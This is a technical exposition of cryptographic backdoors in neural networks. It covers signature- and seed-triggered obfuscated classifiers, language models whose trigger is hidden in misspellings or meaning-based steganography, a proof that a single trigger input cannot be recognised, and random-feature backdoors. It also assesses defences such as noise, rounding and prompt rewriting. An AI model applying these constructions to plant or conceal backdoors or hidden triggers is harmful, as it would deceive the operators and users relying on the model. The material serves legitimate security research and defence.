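The last step of both pipelines turns the obfuscated circuit into a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is difficult because the network is continuous and the circuit is not. When a salary rises past a boundary, one of its binary digits flips from 0 to 1, but the network must pass through the values in between. It therefore gets the digit wrong just above the boundary.

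Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a solution from work by Fearnley and co-authors on the complexity of gradient descent. The possible inputs are divided into small cells, each containing the inputs that share the same first $k$ digits in every coordinate. For an input with $n$ coordinates, the network makes $2n+1$ copies and shifts them by evenly spaced amounts, from zero up to half the width of a cell. It extracts the digits of each copy, runs the circuit on each set of digits and outputs the median result. Each coordinate is too close to a cell boundary in at most one copy, so at least $n+1$ copies, a majority, have correct digits.

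Some of the shifted copies may land in neighbouring cells, and the method works only if the circuit gives similar outputs there. By Theorem 3.7, if the circuit's output changes by at most $\epsilon$ between any two inputs within $2^{-k}$ of each other, then the network's output is within $2\epsilon$ of the circuit's. The honest circuit meets this condition with $\epsilon = 3L/2^k$, by Theorem 3.6. The errors from both conversions add up to at most $7L/2^k$, so the honest obfuscated network's output stays within that distance of the output of the network the maker trained.

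A backdoored circuit violates the condition. Suppose an applicant's normal score is 0.2 and their triggered score is 1. Changing a single low-order digit of the triggered application breaks the signature and returns the score to about 0.2, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.8. The theorem then guarantees only a network within 1.6 of the circuit, which is useless when all scores lie between 0 and 1. In Appendix C.1, Kalavasis and colleagues wrongly apply the honest circuit's smoothness bound to the backdoored one to conclude that the trigger survives the conversion.

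The conclusion still holds because of the construction in Appendix B. Activate produces an input with exactly $k$ digits per coordinate, so the input sits at the lower corner of its cell. The shifts go only upwards and by at most half a cell, so every copy stays in that cell. The circuit may misread the unshifted copy, which lies on the boundary. The other $2n$ copies all have the right digits, including the whole seed and signature, and the circuit outputs $c$ for each of them. The median is therefore $c$, up to rounding in the output bits. If the input were elsewhere in the cell, some copies could cross into neighbouring cells and the trigger could fail, but the maker has no reason to use such inputs.

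The faulty step does not affect undetectability either. The conversion is a public procedure that both makers apply in the same way. Anyone with a test that tells the final networks apart could also tell the obfuscated circuits apart by converting them and running the test.

### How small the trigger can be

Theorem 4.2 puts the parts together. Assume that one-way functions and efficient iO exist, and let $f$ be any trained $L$-Lipschitz network with inputs in $[0,1]^n$ and outputs in $[0,1]$. For any target score $c$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a backdoor whose network $f'$ is white-box undetectable among honest obfuscated versions of $f$. The backdoor is non-replicable, and every triggered input $x'$ satisfies

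$$\|x-x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |f'(x')-c| \le \epsilon.$$

The first condition means that no single coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$. Planting the backdoor takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit, the key lengths, $\log L$ and $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Because the time depends on $\epsilon$ only through $\log(1/\epsilon)$, making the trigger's changes a thousand times smaller requires only ten more binary digits per coordinate.

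The change stays small because Activate doesn't alter the first $k'$ digits, and the remaining digits add up to at most $2^{-k'}$. (Appendix C.1 gives half that figure because of an error in summing the series.) To keep the change below $\epsilon$, the maker sets $k' = \lceil\log_2(1/\epsilon)\rceil$. The appendix has $\log_2(\epsilon)$, which would make $k'$ negative. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ the correct value is 10, and the trigger changes a salary by less than $200.

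The input also needs enough room for the trigger. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature, the length that Ed25519 produces, take up 640 bits. The appendix gives every coordinate enough extra digits to hold the whole trigger, so each field of the loan application would need more than 640 binary digits. Spreading the trigger over the fields requires far fewer digits per field. With 20 numerical fields, 32 low-order digits from each are enough, and if the content takes another 20, each field has 52 digits, which an ordinary double-precision number can just about hold.

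A real loan application probably can't hold the trigger. A salary up to $200,000 in whole cents has only about 24 meaningful binary digits, and the 52nd digit stands for less than a ten-billionth of a dollar. If the bank's form rounds to the nearest cent, it destroys the trigger before the model receives it. The trigger would fit in a hundred such fields, using about seven binary digits of each and changing a salary by a few dollars at most. Images have much more room. The theorem assumes that inputs are real numbers with as many digits as the maker wants, so the problem doesn't arise there.

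### Adding noise to the inputs

Kalavasis and colleagues suggest adding noise to each input before the model receives it, much the same defence as for the plain signature check. In the example with 20 fields, noise of about a cent on each would erase most of the trigger's digits and hardly affect the score of a clean input. Rounding would do the same without randomness. The bank can use either method without the original weights or any knowledge of what is inside the model, because it controls the inputs.

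They reply that a modified attack could survive such a fix, but they do not construct one. They compare the situation to the history of cryptographic backdoors, in which each defence prompted a new attack, and say their main contribution is to show that such vulnerabilities exist. Their reply is plausible, since Goldwasser and colleagues had already pointed out that a maker who knows the noise in advance can design the trigger around it. The maker could move the trigger into higher digits that the noise leaves intact. But each higher digit doubles the possible change to the application, so a customer might have to misstate a salary by thousands of dollars rather than adjust it slightly. A bank can also make such an attack harder by choosing its noise level after delivery and keeping it secret.

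Goldwasser and colleagues wanted formal proofs partly to end the contest between people who plant backdoors and people who look for them. Theorem 3.2 settles the question of detection in obfuscated models, as long as its assumptions hold. But the contest continues because a bank can use noise to disable a trigger without knowing whether one exists.

Noise can also expose a backdoor once customers start using it. Undetectability is only guaranteed against a tester who has just the model, but a bank also has the submitted applications, some of which may contain triggers. It could score each application twice, once as submitted and once with its low-order digits altered. In a clean network the score would barely change, but in a backdoored one a triggered application's score might drop from 1 to 0.2. The bank would then know that the model had a backdoor and which customer had used it.

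## The obfuscation method applied to language models

Kalavasis and colleagues also apply their obfuscated backdoor to language models. The trigger now switches from an honest model to a complete second model, whereas in the classifier it only overrode a score. They imagine a student who uses a backdoored assistant to alter academic records, and someone who manipulates ticket prices through an airline's chatbot that would behave properly with everyone else.

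The classifier's trigger is in the low-order digits of its input, which a prompt doesn't have. A token is an entry in a fixed list. If "refund" is number 4,017, number 4,018 may be "violin", with nothing in between. The maker therefore has to hide the trigger in the choice of words or their spelling.

### Hiding a seed in the spelling

Steganography is the practice of concealing one message inside another. Definition 4.5 of Kalavasis and colleagues expresses it as a pair of functions. Write $\mathcal T$ for the vocabulary, $k$ for the number of tokens in the window and $M$ for the length of the secret in bits. Then

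$$\sigma:\mathcal T^k\times\{0,1\}^M\to\mathcal T^k,\qquad \sigma^{-1}:\mathcal T^k\to\{0,1\}^M,\qquad \sigma^{-1}(\sigma(x,m))=m \text{ for all } x, m.$$

The function $\sigma$ takes a prompt $x$ and a secret string $m$ and returns an altered prompt, from which $\sigma^{-1}$ recovers $m$. Despite the notation, $\sigma^{-1}$ does not recover $x$. It returns a string for every prompt, even one with nothing hidden in it.

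Their illustration uses typing errors. Each word in a dictionary has a standard spelling, which stands for 0, and a common misspelling, which stands for 1. To hide 1001 in the words "received", "separate", "tomorrow" and "address", a customer types "recieved", "separate", "tomorrow" and "adress".

At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed needs 128 words if every word has a usable misspelling. If only one word in ten has one, the customer needs 1,280 words. A random seed contains about 64 ones, so either text has about 64 misspellings. In the 128-word text, that is about half the words, and anyone who read the prompt would notice. A code that stores the seed in the choice of which words to misspell needs far fewer errors. There are about $2^{132}$ ways to choose 19 words out of 1,000, so 19 errors in a 1,000-word text could represent any 128-bit seed.

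Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a steganographic function exists and call its implementation beyond the scope of their work. Taken literally, this assumption is very weak, because the definition does not require the altered prompt to resemble the original. A function that discards the prompt and writes the secret as a row of "yes" and "no" satisfies the definition, as long as the window has room for $M$ tokens. But the definition also requires every prompt to be able to carry every secret, and the spelling code fails this requirement for a five-word prompt.

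An attacker also needs the altered prompt to keep its meaning and look ordinary, which the definition does not require. Cryptographers have a formal version of the second requirement. In *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025) call a scheme secure if no efficient observer can tell texts with hidden messages from texts without them.

### Two models behind one check

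Definition 4.7 says what a backdoored language model is. Let $f$ be the honest model, $\hat f$ a malicious one, and $E$ a condition that is either 0 or 1 for each decoded string. A model $f'$ is backdoored if, for every prompt $t$,

$$f'(t)\approx\begin{cases}\hat f(t) & \text{if } E(\sigma^{-1}(t))=1,\\ f(t) & \text{if } E(\sigma^{-1}(t))=0.\end{cases}$$

This definition describes only how the model behaves. It doesn't require triggered prompts to be rare or hard to find, and it counts even an honest model as backdoored if $E$ is never 1. All the secrecy has to come from the choice of $E$ and from obfuscation.

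For $E$, Kalavasis and colleagues take the seed check from their classifier. The maker draws a secret seed $s^*$, stores the output of the pseudorandom generator on it, and combines the circuits $C$ and $\hat C$ of the two models:

$$\tilde C(t)=\begin{cases}\hat C(t) & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(\sigma^{-1}(t))=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*),\\ C(t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The maker then obfuscates $\tilde C$ and converts the result into a network. To trigger the backdoor, Activate replaces the prompt $t$ with $t'=\sigma(t,s^*)$, without using a signature.

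Theorem 4.9 assumes that one-way functions, efficient iO and a steganographic function exist. For any trained language model $f$ and any malicious model $\hat f$, there is then a backdoor with these properties:

1. Planting it takes time polynomial in the sizes of the two circuits, the size of the vocabulary and the key lengths.
2. The backdoored network $f'$ is white-box undetectable among honest obfuscated versions of $f$.
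3. Every triggered prompt satisfies $f'(t')=\hat f(t')$.

The time bound should also include the circuit that computes $\sigma^{-1}$, since the maker has to build it into the model and the definition does not limit its size.

The third property holds because $\sigma^{-1}$ recovers $s^*$ from $t'$ and $s^*$ passes the check. The second follows from the proof for classifiers, which replaces the stored string with a random one that no seed can match. That argument works wherever the seed comes from, whether spare digits or the wording of the prompt the model is answering. It also doesn't depend on how well $\sigma$ hides its message, because the tester has only the model. Even a tester who knew the spelling code could not tell whether a given model responds to it.

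Ordinary users won't set off the backdoor by accident, because a prompt written without knowledge of $s^*$ has a negligible chance of passing the check.

Text is easier to handle than numbers in one respect, because the circuit can read a prompt exactly. Kalavasis and colleagues represent each token as a one-hot encoding, a list of bits with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. ReLU units can reproduce logical gates exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, so converting the circuit back to a network doesn't require the shifted copies and the median that the classifier needed. A language model's output, however, is a probability for every token, and the circuit has to output those probabilities to a fixed number of binary digits, which introduces a small rounding error. Kalavasis and colleagues say that the circuit's outputs can also be read as one-hot vectors, but such a vector identifies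 only one token.

The padding problem is worse for language models than for classifiers. An honest company would have to add as many idle gates as a whole second model would need. If the two models are equally large and share no gates, this doubles the circuit, and the company would have no reason of its own to do that.

### Copying a trigger, and losing one

Without a signature, the seed alone activates the backdoor in any prompt. Someone who saw one triggered message to the airline could copy its pattern of misspellings, word by word, onto a different request without knowing what the pattern meant. A defender who caught one triggered message and knew the code could also read the seed and block every later prompt that contains it.

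The undetectability theorem doesn't cover a defender who has found triggered prompts. Kaneko studies defenders who have labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, and treats detecting that a trigger exists and reconstructing it as separate problems.

Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability for language models to future work because they are not sure how to define it. In a classifier, the most significant digits of the input are signed, and the remaining digits hold the signature. A prompt has no such division, but the spelling code could provide one, with the corrected text as the content and the misspellings carrying its signature. A 512-bit signature and a 128-bit seed would take 640 words at one bit per word. This would not work with a steganographic function that reworded whole sentences, because there would be no fixed text to sign.

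The third property also guarantees only one malicious token, because $f'(t')$ is a distribution over the next token. To produce the second token, the program runs the model on the prompt plus the first token, and Definition 4.5 does not ensure that $\sigma^{-1}$ still finds the seed in this longer text. The spelling code would still work if $\sigma^{-1}$ read only the first 128 usable words, but with a code that depended on the whole window, the program might return to the honest model's output after one token.

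Even a well-chosen code fails once the trigger leaves the window. When a text grows longer than $k$ tokens, the model uses only the last $k$. Suppose the window holds 4,000 tokens and the triggered prompt takes up the first 200. After 3,800 tokens of reply the window is full, and each further token pushes out the oldest one. Once the first word of the code drops out, the decoded string no longer matches the seed and the network behaves like the honest model again, possibly in the middle of a sentence. The malicious part of the reply is still in the window, so the honest model might continue with similar text, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

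The user could type the trigger again. The malicious model could also write the trigger into its own reply, which becomes part of the window, but it would have to copy the seed from the prompt. If the maker stored the seed $s^*$ inside $\hat C$ instead, the undetectability proof would fail, because it requires that someone could build the whole circuit without knowing the seed. Kalavasis and colleagues mention that the model drops old tokens but don't discuss what this does to the backdoor.

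### A circuit in place of a transformer

Theorem 4.9 treats a language model as any function from a window of $k$ tokens to a distribution over the next one. A transformer fits this definition, and so does a lookup table. The theorem therefore doesn't preserve the model's architecture. The maker delivers a network that simulates an obfuscated circuit gate by gate, with no recognisable attention layers and none of the original weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,000, the one-hot input alone has 200 million bits.

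A buyer who had ordered a transformer would see immediately that the obfuscated network wasn't one. The buyer also couldn't fine-tune it in the usual way, because the weights adjusted in training would no longer be there. The theorem guarantees only that the buyer can't tell whether the network contains a second model, and only if honest suppliers deliver obfuscated networks too. No honest supplier does, because nobody can yet run indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) on a circuit of useful size.

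The later papers that discuss the method focus on this weakness. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, and they call those models less natural than the networks in their own theorem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) sets the method aside because iO remains impractical, and turns to already trained image classifiers. Neither paper disputes the proof, but the objection that Theorem 4.9 compares two kinds of model that nobody makes seems fair.

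Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and ran no experiments. They suggest that heuristic obfuscation, which has no security proof, might lead to working versions. These might be hard to detect in practice, but Theorem 4.9 would not apply to them.

### Rewriting the prompt

As a defence, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that a second language model could correct the typing errors in each prompt before the first model reads it. This works very well against the spelling code. The seed has to be exactly right and each word encodes one bit, so correcting a single misspelling disables the trigger.

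They reply, as they do for noise in the classifier, that a modified attack could get past the fix. They don't construct one, and the version they published at NeurIPS has no section on defences. They are right only if a hidden message can survive rewriting.

In older schemes, the hidden message can't be recovered after the text is edited. Perry and colleagues describe Meteor, a 2021 system in which the sender and the receiver run the same language model and the hidden bits decide which of several likely words comes next. After "At the museum I saw a Tyrannosaurus", almost the only likely word is "Rex", so that position can't hide anything. Replacing a few words with synonyms makes the message unreadable.

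Perry and colleagues built two sturdier schemes. One uses secret keys to make some words slightly more likely than others. It handled paraphrasing of up to 5% of the text, but its performance fell quickly beyond that. The other hides bits in the meaning of the text. An embedding model turns each chunk of text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a hash function reduces the list to one bit, usually the same bit for passages with similar meanings. To hide a bit, the sender generates chunks until one produces the right value, which took between two and three attempts on average. The hidden messages survived intact in tests even when the attack paraphrased half of the chunks.

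Those messages were only 3 bits long, and the tests used 20 texts. A backdoor trigger needs all 128 bits of the seed, and a defender would paraphrase the whole prompt. When Perry and colleagues paraphrased individual chunks, the bit stayed the same in 77% to 97% of cases, depending on the hash function and the length of the text. Even at 97%, all 128 bits would survive only about 2% of the time if errors were independent.

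The sender can compensate by repeating each bit. If 95% of bits survive, sending each one five times and taking the majority gives an 86% chance of recovering the whole seed. That takes 640 chunks, or almost 10,000 words if each chunk is a 15-word sentence. A more efficient error-correcting code would shorten the prompt. At the 0.7 cents per hidden byte that Perry and colleagues measured, even five copies cost less than a dollar. But the maker would have to build the embedding model into the circuit as part of $\sigma^{-1}$, and honest makers would have to pad their circuits to match.

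*STEAD* (2026) proves that a message hidden in text from a diffusion language model can survive tampering. Such a model fills in a passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In each round, the scheme classes some share of the positions as robust, and the message survives if the total rate of tampering is less than half the smallest of these shares. No share can exceed 100%, so the guarantee never covers a rewriter that changes half of the text or more, though it could cover one that only corrects scattered errors.

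So the reply is partly right. Correcting spelling would not stop a trigger built on the newer schemes, and a full paraphrase might not either, because preserving the meaning of every sentence also tends to preserve the bits encoded in that meaning. But the trigger becomes long, so an operator can summarize each message in a few sentences, which leaves no room for the seed. This suits a customer who wants to change a flight, since that rarely takes 10,000 words. A service that reviews contracts or computer code can't do it, because the exact wording matters. The rewriter also has to come from a different supplier, since a backdoored one could pass the trigger along.

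An operator who keeps both versions of a prompt can run the model on each and compare the answers. The results are harder to interpret than those of the same test on loan scores, because even a language model without a backdoor responds a little differently when the wording changes. Still, if a chatbot cut the fare only for the unedited prompt, the airline would have good reason to investigate.

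## One altered answer hidden inside an obfuscated program

The bank and the airline can look for a trigger while the model is in use, by altering a submitted input and comparing the answers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of defence in general. The defender receives the complete model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. Theorem 5.5 shows that no efficient method works for every model, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist.

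The theorem concerns Boolean circuits that take $n$ bits and return one. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, where the researchers worked, explains that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. They can represent a larger output by returning one bit of it at a time.

### A game with one suspect input

An attacker and a defender play in this order:

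1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses an altered function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ and differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $(f, x)$, where $x$ is a fresh draw from $D$, or $(f^*, x^*)$. The defender must say which.

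A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. They can read the circuit, run it on other inputs and draw more inputs from $D$, but have no clean copy to compare it with.

If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing $f$, even a defender with unlimited time could lose. Suppose inputs have four bits, $D$ is uniform and the trigger is 0110. The attacker could choose an $f$ that returns 1 only on 0110, and an $f^*$ that returns 1 only on another random input, such as 1011. Either way, the defender sees a function that returns 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated input. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor from $f$ and presented the result as the backdoored model. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has fixed $f$ prevents this.

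Christiano and colleagues prove that, under this rule, a defender with unlimited computation almost always wins if the two functions differ rarely enough, and an efficient defender can win for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. The attacker in Theorem 5.5 therefore needs functions that nobody can learn efficiently.

### A key that fails at one point

A pseudorandom function has this property. It uses a short key $K$ to determine an answer for each of the $2^n$ possible inputs. Without $K$, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the answers from random bits, even if it chooses which inputs to query.

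In a puncturable pseudorandom function, the owner of $K$ can also make an altered key $K\{x^*\}$ that works everywhere except at $x^*$. Write $F_K(x)$ for the answer on $x$ under the key $K$. For every other input $x$, the punctured key gives the same answer as the original:

$$F_{K\{x^*\}}(x) = F_K(x) \quad\text{for all } x \ne x^*.$$

At $x^*$ itself, the true answer still looks random to someone who has the punctured key and knows the point. For every polynomial-time test $A$ and a random bit $b$,

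$$\left|\Pr[A(K\{x^*\}, x^*, F_K(x^*))=1] - \Pr[A(K\{x^*\}, x^*, b)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Boneh, Lewi and Wu, in *Constraining Pseudorandom Functions Privately*, describe how to puncture a classic pseudorandom function by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. The inputs are the leaves of a binary tree, and the key is at the root. At each node, a pseudorandom generator doubles the length of the string, then the left half goes to the left child and the right half to the right child. An input's bits give the path from the root to its leaf, left for each 0 and right for each 1, and the function's answer is the first bit of the string at that leaf.

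To puncture the key at $x^*$, its owner deletes the root and keeps only the strings at the nodes that branch off the path to $x^*$. These strings are enough to compute every leaf except the one for $x^*$. A punctured key for 128-bit inputs has 128 strings, one for each level of the tree, and takes up about two kilobytes if each string is 128 bits long.

### A toy case with sixteen inputs

Four-bit inputs give sixteen leaves. If the trigger is 0110, the path from the root runs through the nodes 0, 01 and 011. The nodes that branch off this path are 1, 00, 010 and 0111, which lead to eight, four, two and one of the leaves, respectively. The answers in this table are invented, whereas in a real program the key would determine them.

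| Inputs | Where the altered program gets the answer | Original answers | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1111 | String at node 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | The same |
| 0000 to 0011 | String at node 00 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | The same |
| 0100 and 0101 | String at node 010 | 0, 0 | The same |
| 0111 | String at node 0111 | 1 | The same |
| 0110 | A stored bit | 1 | 0 |

Before obfuscation, the original program contains $K$ and computes all sixteen answers from it. The altered program contains the four strings and a stored 0. Fifteen of the sixteen answers are the same, although the code is very different.

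Anyone who read the unobfuscated altered program would see the special case for 0110. The four strings also reveal that input because, as Boneh and colleagues note, someone with a punctured key of this kind can reconstruct the path to the missing leaf. The attacker therefore obfuscates both programs.

Four bits are too few for secrecy because the proof uses a key as long as the input, which leaves only sixteen possible keys. A defender could compute the table for each key and look for a table that matches the model on all but one input. With 128 bits, the same search would have to cover $2^{128}$ keys.

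### The four pairs

In the proof, $D$ is the uniform distribution and the attacker picks $K$ at random. Let $C_K$ be a circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key $K$. The original function is $f = iO(C_K)$, and the altered one is

$$f^* = iO\left(x \mapsto \begin{cases} C_{K\{x^*\}}(x) & \text{if } x \ne x^*,\\ 1 - C_K(x^*) & \text{if } x = x^*. \end{cases}\right)$$

The attacker calculates the value in the second line beforehand and stores only the resulting bit, so $K$ itself doesn't appear in the program.

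The proof also needs an intermediate function $g$, built in the same way as $f^*$ but with the correct bit $C_K(x^*)$ in the second line. In the toy case, its program contains the four strings and a stored 1. The defender never receives $g$. It links the two pairs in the game:

$$(f, x) \;\equiv\; (f, x^*) \;\approx_c\; (g, x^*) \;\approx_c\; (f^*, x^*).$$

The first two pairs have exactly the same distribution, which is what $\equiv$ means here. The attacker fixed $f$ before the trigger $x^*$ was drawn at random, so $x^*$ is as unrelated to $f$ as any fresh input. This step needs no cryptographic assumption.

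Going from $f$ to $g$ relies on iO. The two programs give the same answer on every input, including 0110 in the toy case, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated forms apart. Knowing $x^*$ doesn't help, because the guarantee holds even for someone who has seen both programs before obfuscation. The programs must also be the same size, so the attacker, who makes both, has to pad the shorter one. The written proof doesn't mention this size requirement.

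Going from $g$ to $f^*$ flips the stored bit, and puncturing hides the change. Suppose some efficient test could tell the last two pairs apart with advantage $\alpha$. Someone who holds $K\{x^*\}$, the point $x^*$ and a bit $b$ could write $b$ into the program, obfuscate it and run the test. The program is $g$ if $b$ is the true answer, and is equally likely to be $g$ or $f^*$ if $b$ is random. The test would therefore tell the true answer from a random bit with advantage $\alpha/2$, so $\alpha$ must be negligible. This step needs the obfuscator to be fast but doesn't need it to hide anything.

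One-way functions are enough to build the puncturable function, so the theorem assumes only one-way functions and iO. The defender's total advantage is at most the sum over the three steps, which is negligible, so for any polynomial $p$, an efficient defender wins with probability below $\tfrac12 + 1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. This probability is an average over random keys, so for each defender there is at least one key on which it does no better than its average.

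Requiring the two functions to differ on a smaller fraction of inputs would not help the defender, because they already differ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs, a fraction smaller than one over any polynomial in $n$.

### With the trigger in hand

Theorem 5.5 also implies both of the weaker kinds of secrecy. If the defender ignores the input, the theorem implies that $f$ and $f^*$ are computationally indistinguishable, so the backdoor is white-box undetectable among obfuscated pseudorandom functions. The backdoor is also unelicitable, because if an efficient search could find $x^*$ from $f^*$ with more than negligible probability, the defender could compare its result with the suspect input. With the original function, the two would match only with probability $2^{-n}$, so a match would almost certainly mean a backdoor.

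Here the defender can have the trigger input and still not recognise it, a case the earlier undetectability theorems do not cover. Adding noise to a triggered loan application could often expose it, but this doesn't help with a pseudorandom function, where changing any bit of any input gives an unrelated answer. The new answer differs from the first about half the time, whether or not the input was the trigger, so averaging over noisy copies gives about one half everywhere.

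In exchange, the attacker gets a much less useful backdoor. The earlier designs have an Activate algorithm that can turn any loan application into a triggered one. Here, the altered answer appears on only one randomly chosen input, so a consultancy couldn't sell approvals, because its customers would all have to submit the same random application. A puncturable function can have several missing points, but the theorem covers only one.

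### Where the defender still wins

The original function in the proof is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and no one would use one to approve loans. A loan officer has some idea of the right answer and would be surprised to see a large loan approved for an applicant with no income, whereas in the toy case 0 and 1 are equally plausible answers for 0110. The theorem rules out a single efficient method for all circuits of polynomial size, but a method could still exist for the models people want to use. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether one exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, which nobody can learn efficiently if a standard problem in number theory is hard.

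A defender who has the secret key $K$ wins easily by computing $C_K$ on the suspect input and comparing the result with the model's answer. In the toy case, $K$ gives 1 on 0110 and the altered model returns 0, so 0110 must be the trigger. The last step of the proof fails here because the true answer no longer looks random to someone with the full key. A clean copy of $f$ would work just as well as the key. The attacker can delete both the key and the clean copy after building $f^*$, but Christiano and colleagues suggest that, for trained models, access to the training process might help a defender in a similar way.

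The theorem also depends on iO. The attacker obfuscates only pseudorandom functions, with or without one changed answer. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that, if learning with errors is hard enough, a suitable obfuscator for pseudorandom functions would yield iO for all circuits, so building one would solve most of the general problem.

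There is also no firm basis yet for applying Theorem 5.5 to a defender with a large quantum computer. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026) point out in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* that quantum attacks break one of the assumptions Jain and colleagues used to build iO. No one has a replacement that rests on well-founded assumptions and resists such attacks, and several newer assumptions proposed for the purpose have already failed.

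The Alignment Research Center suggests that the attacker might be able to use a private puncturable function instead of iO. With such a function, nobody can efficiently tell a key punctured at one point from a key punctured at another. The attacker could use a key punctured at a random point as the original function, and the same key punctured at the trigger as the altered one. But a private punctured key returns an unpredictable bit at its missing point, which would match the original answer about half the time. The attacker would have to make sure that the two answers differed without revealing where.

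## Secret directions in the weights, from random networks to vision transformers

The white-box undetectable backdoors described so far all depend on obfuscation. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability without it for two simple kinds of network, in which the first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. A dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Every first-layer weight vector then has a slight regularity along one secret direction, and shifting an input along that direction triggers the backdoor. In 2026, two groups tried to extend the idea to trained image classifiers.

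### Cosines that all flip together

The first kind of network uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, it computes $m$ cosines and takes the sign of a weighted sum:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Each $g_i$ consists of $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training determines only the weights $w_i$.

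A cosine changes sign when its angle shifts by half a turn. The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $\omega$ and draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal, except that $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ almost always lies very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding $\omega$ to the input then moves every cosine by some number of full turns plus a half:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+\omega\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

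If three features contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and the answer is +1. Adding $\omega$ changes the sum to −0.7 and the answer to −1. This works for any weights $w_i$, including those from training methods designed to resist adversarial examples, as long as the sum isn't so close to zero that the small errors in the half-integers decide its sign.

Cryptographers call such vectors "Gaussian pancakes" because they lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to $\omega$. Anyone who knows $\omega$ can easily see the layers. Telling these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones without knowing $\omega$ means solving continuous learning with errors, a version of learning with errors that uses real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary integer lattices.

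The undetectability proof starts with someone who receives vectors of unknown origin. They can use the vectors as a first layer, train the last layer as usual and give the network to a tester. If the tester can spot a backdoor, the vectors came from the pancake distribution. The proof holds even if the tester has the training data and the random numbers.

A client can therefore demand proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them jointly so that one honest party is enough to keep them random. But this only helps a client who already knows which algorithm to run, and a bank that hires a consultancy for its expertise usually doesn't know that.

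Unlike the signature design, this backdoor is easy to replicate. The trigger is the same vector $\omega$ for every input, so anyone who sees one loan application before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to recover $\omega$, then add it to any other application.

### Strangers can do better than the key

Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples found using its key with the best ones that anyone can find efficiently without it. They put the strength of the cosine network's backdoor below one, so people without the key can find better adversarial examples than the key's owner can by using it.

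They don't give the calculation, but the formula for $h$ shows why this is plausible. A step of length 1 in a random direction shifts the phase of each cosine by a random amount, typically about one full turn. Averaged over directions, this multiplies the original sum by about $e^{-2\pi^2}$, or three billionths. For any one direction, the new sum is therefore almost all noise, about equally likely to be positive or negative, so the answer flips about half the time. Someone who can query the model needs only a few tries to flip it, using a step at most half as long as the key.

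Goldwasser and colleagues had expected the backdoor to need a far smaller change to the input than a natural adversarial example, which they put at about $\sqrt d$. The undetectability proof still holds, but the secret gives its owner little beyond a way to flip the network's output on the first try. Bogdanov and colleagues designed their own backdoor, also in a random first layer, so that the key provably gives its owner an advantage.

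### Slightly more variance in one direction

The second network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It averages the features $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$ and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from the normal distribution $\mathcal N(0,I)$, which has variance 1 in every direction. A dishonest one draws from

$$g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\;I+\theta vv^{\top}),$$

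where $v$ is a secret vector of length 1 and $\theta$ is a small positive number. Along any direction $u$ of length 1, the variance is now $1+\theta\langle u,v\rangle^2$. It is $1+\theta$ along $v$ itself and still 1 at right angles to $v$. The vector is also sparse, with at most about $\sqrt d$ non-zero coordinates, or 31 out of 1,000.

To trigger the backdoor, its owner adds $\lambda v$ to the input. On an ordinary input of length 1, the features average $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40. The trigger raises this to about

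$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\lambda^2(1+\theta)}{2\pi}}.$$

With $\theta=0.5$ and $\lambda=3$, the average is 1.52, well above any threshold useful on ordinary inputs. The backdoor can only turn −1 into +1.

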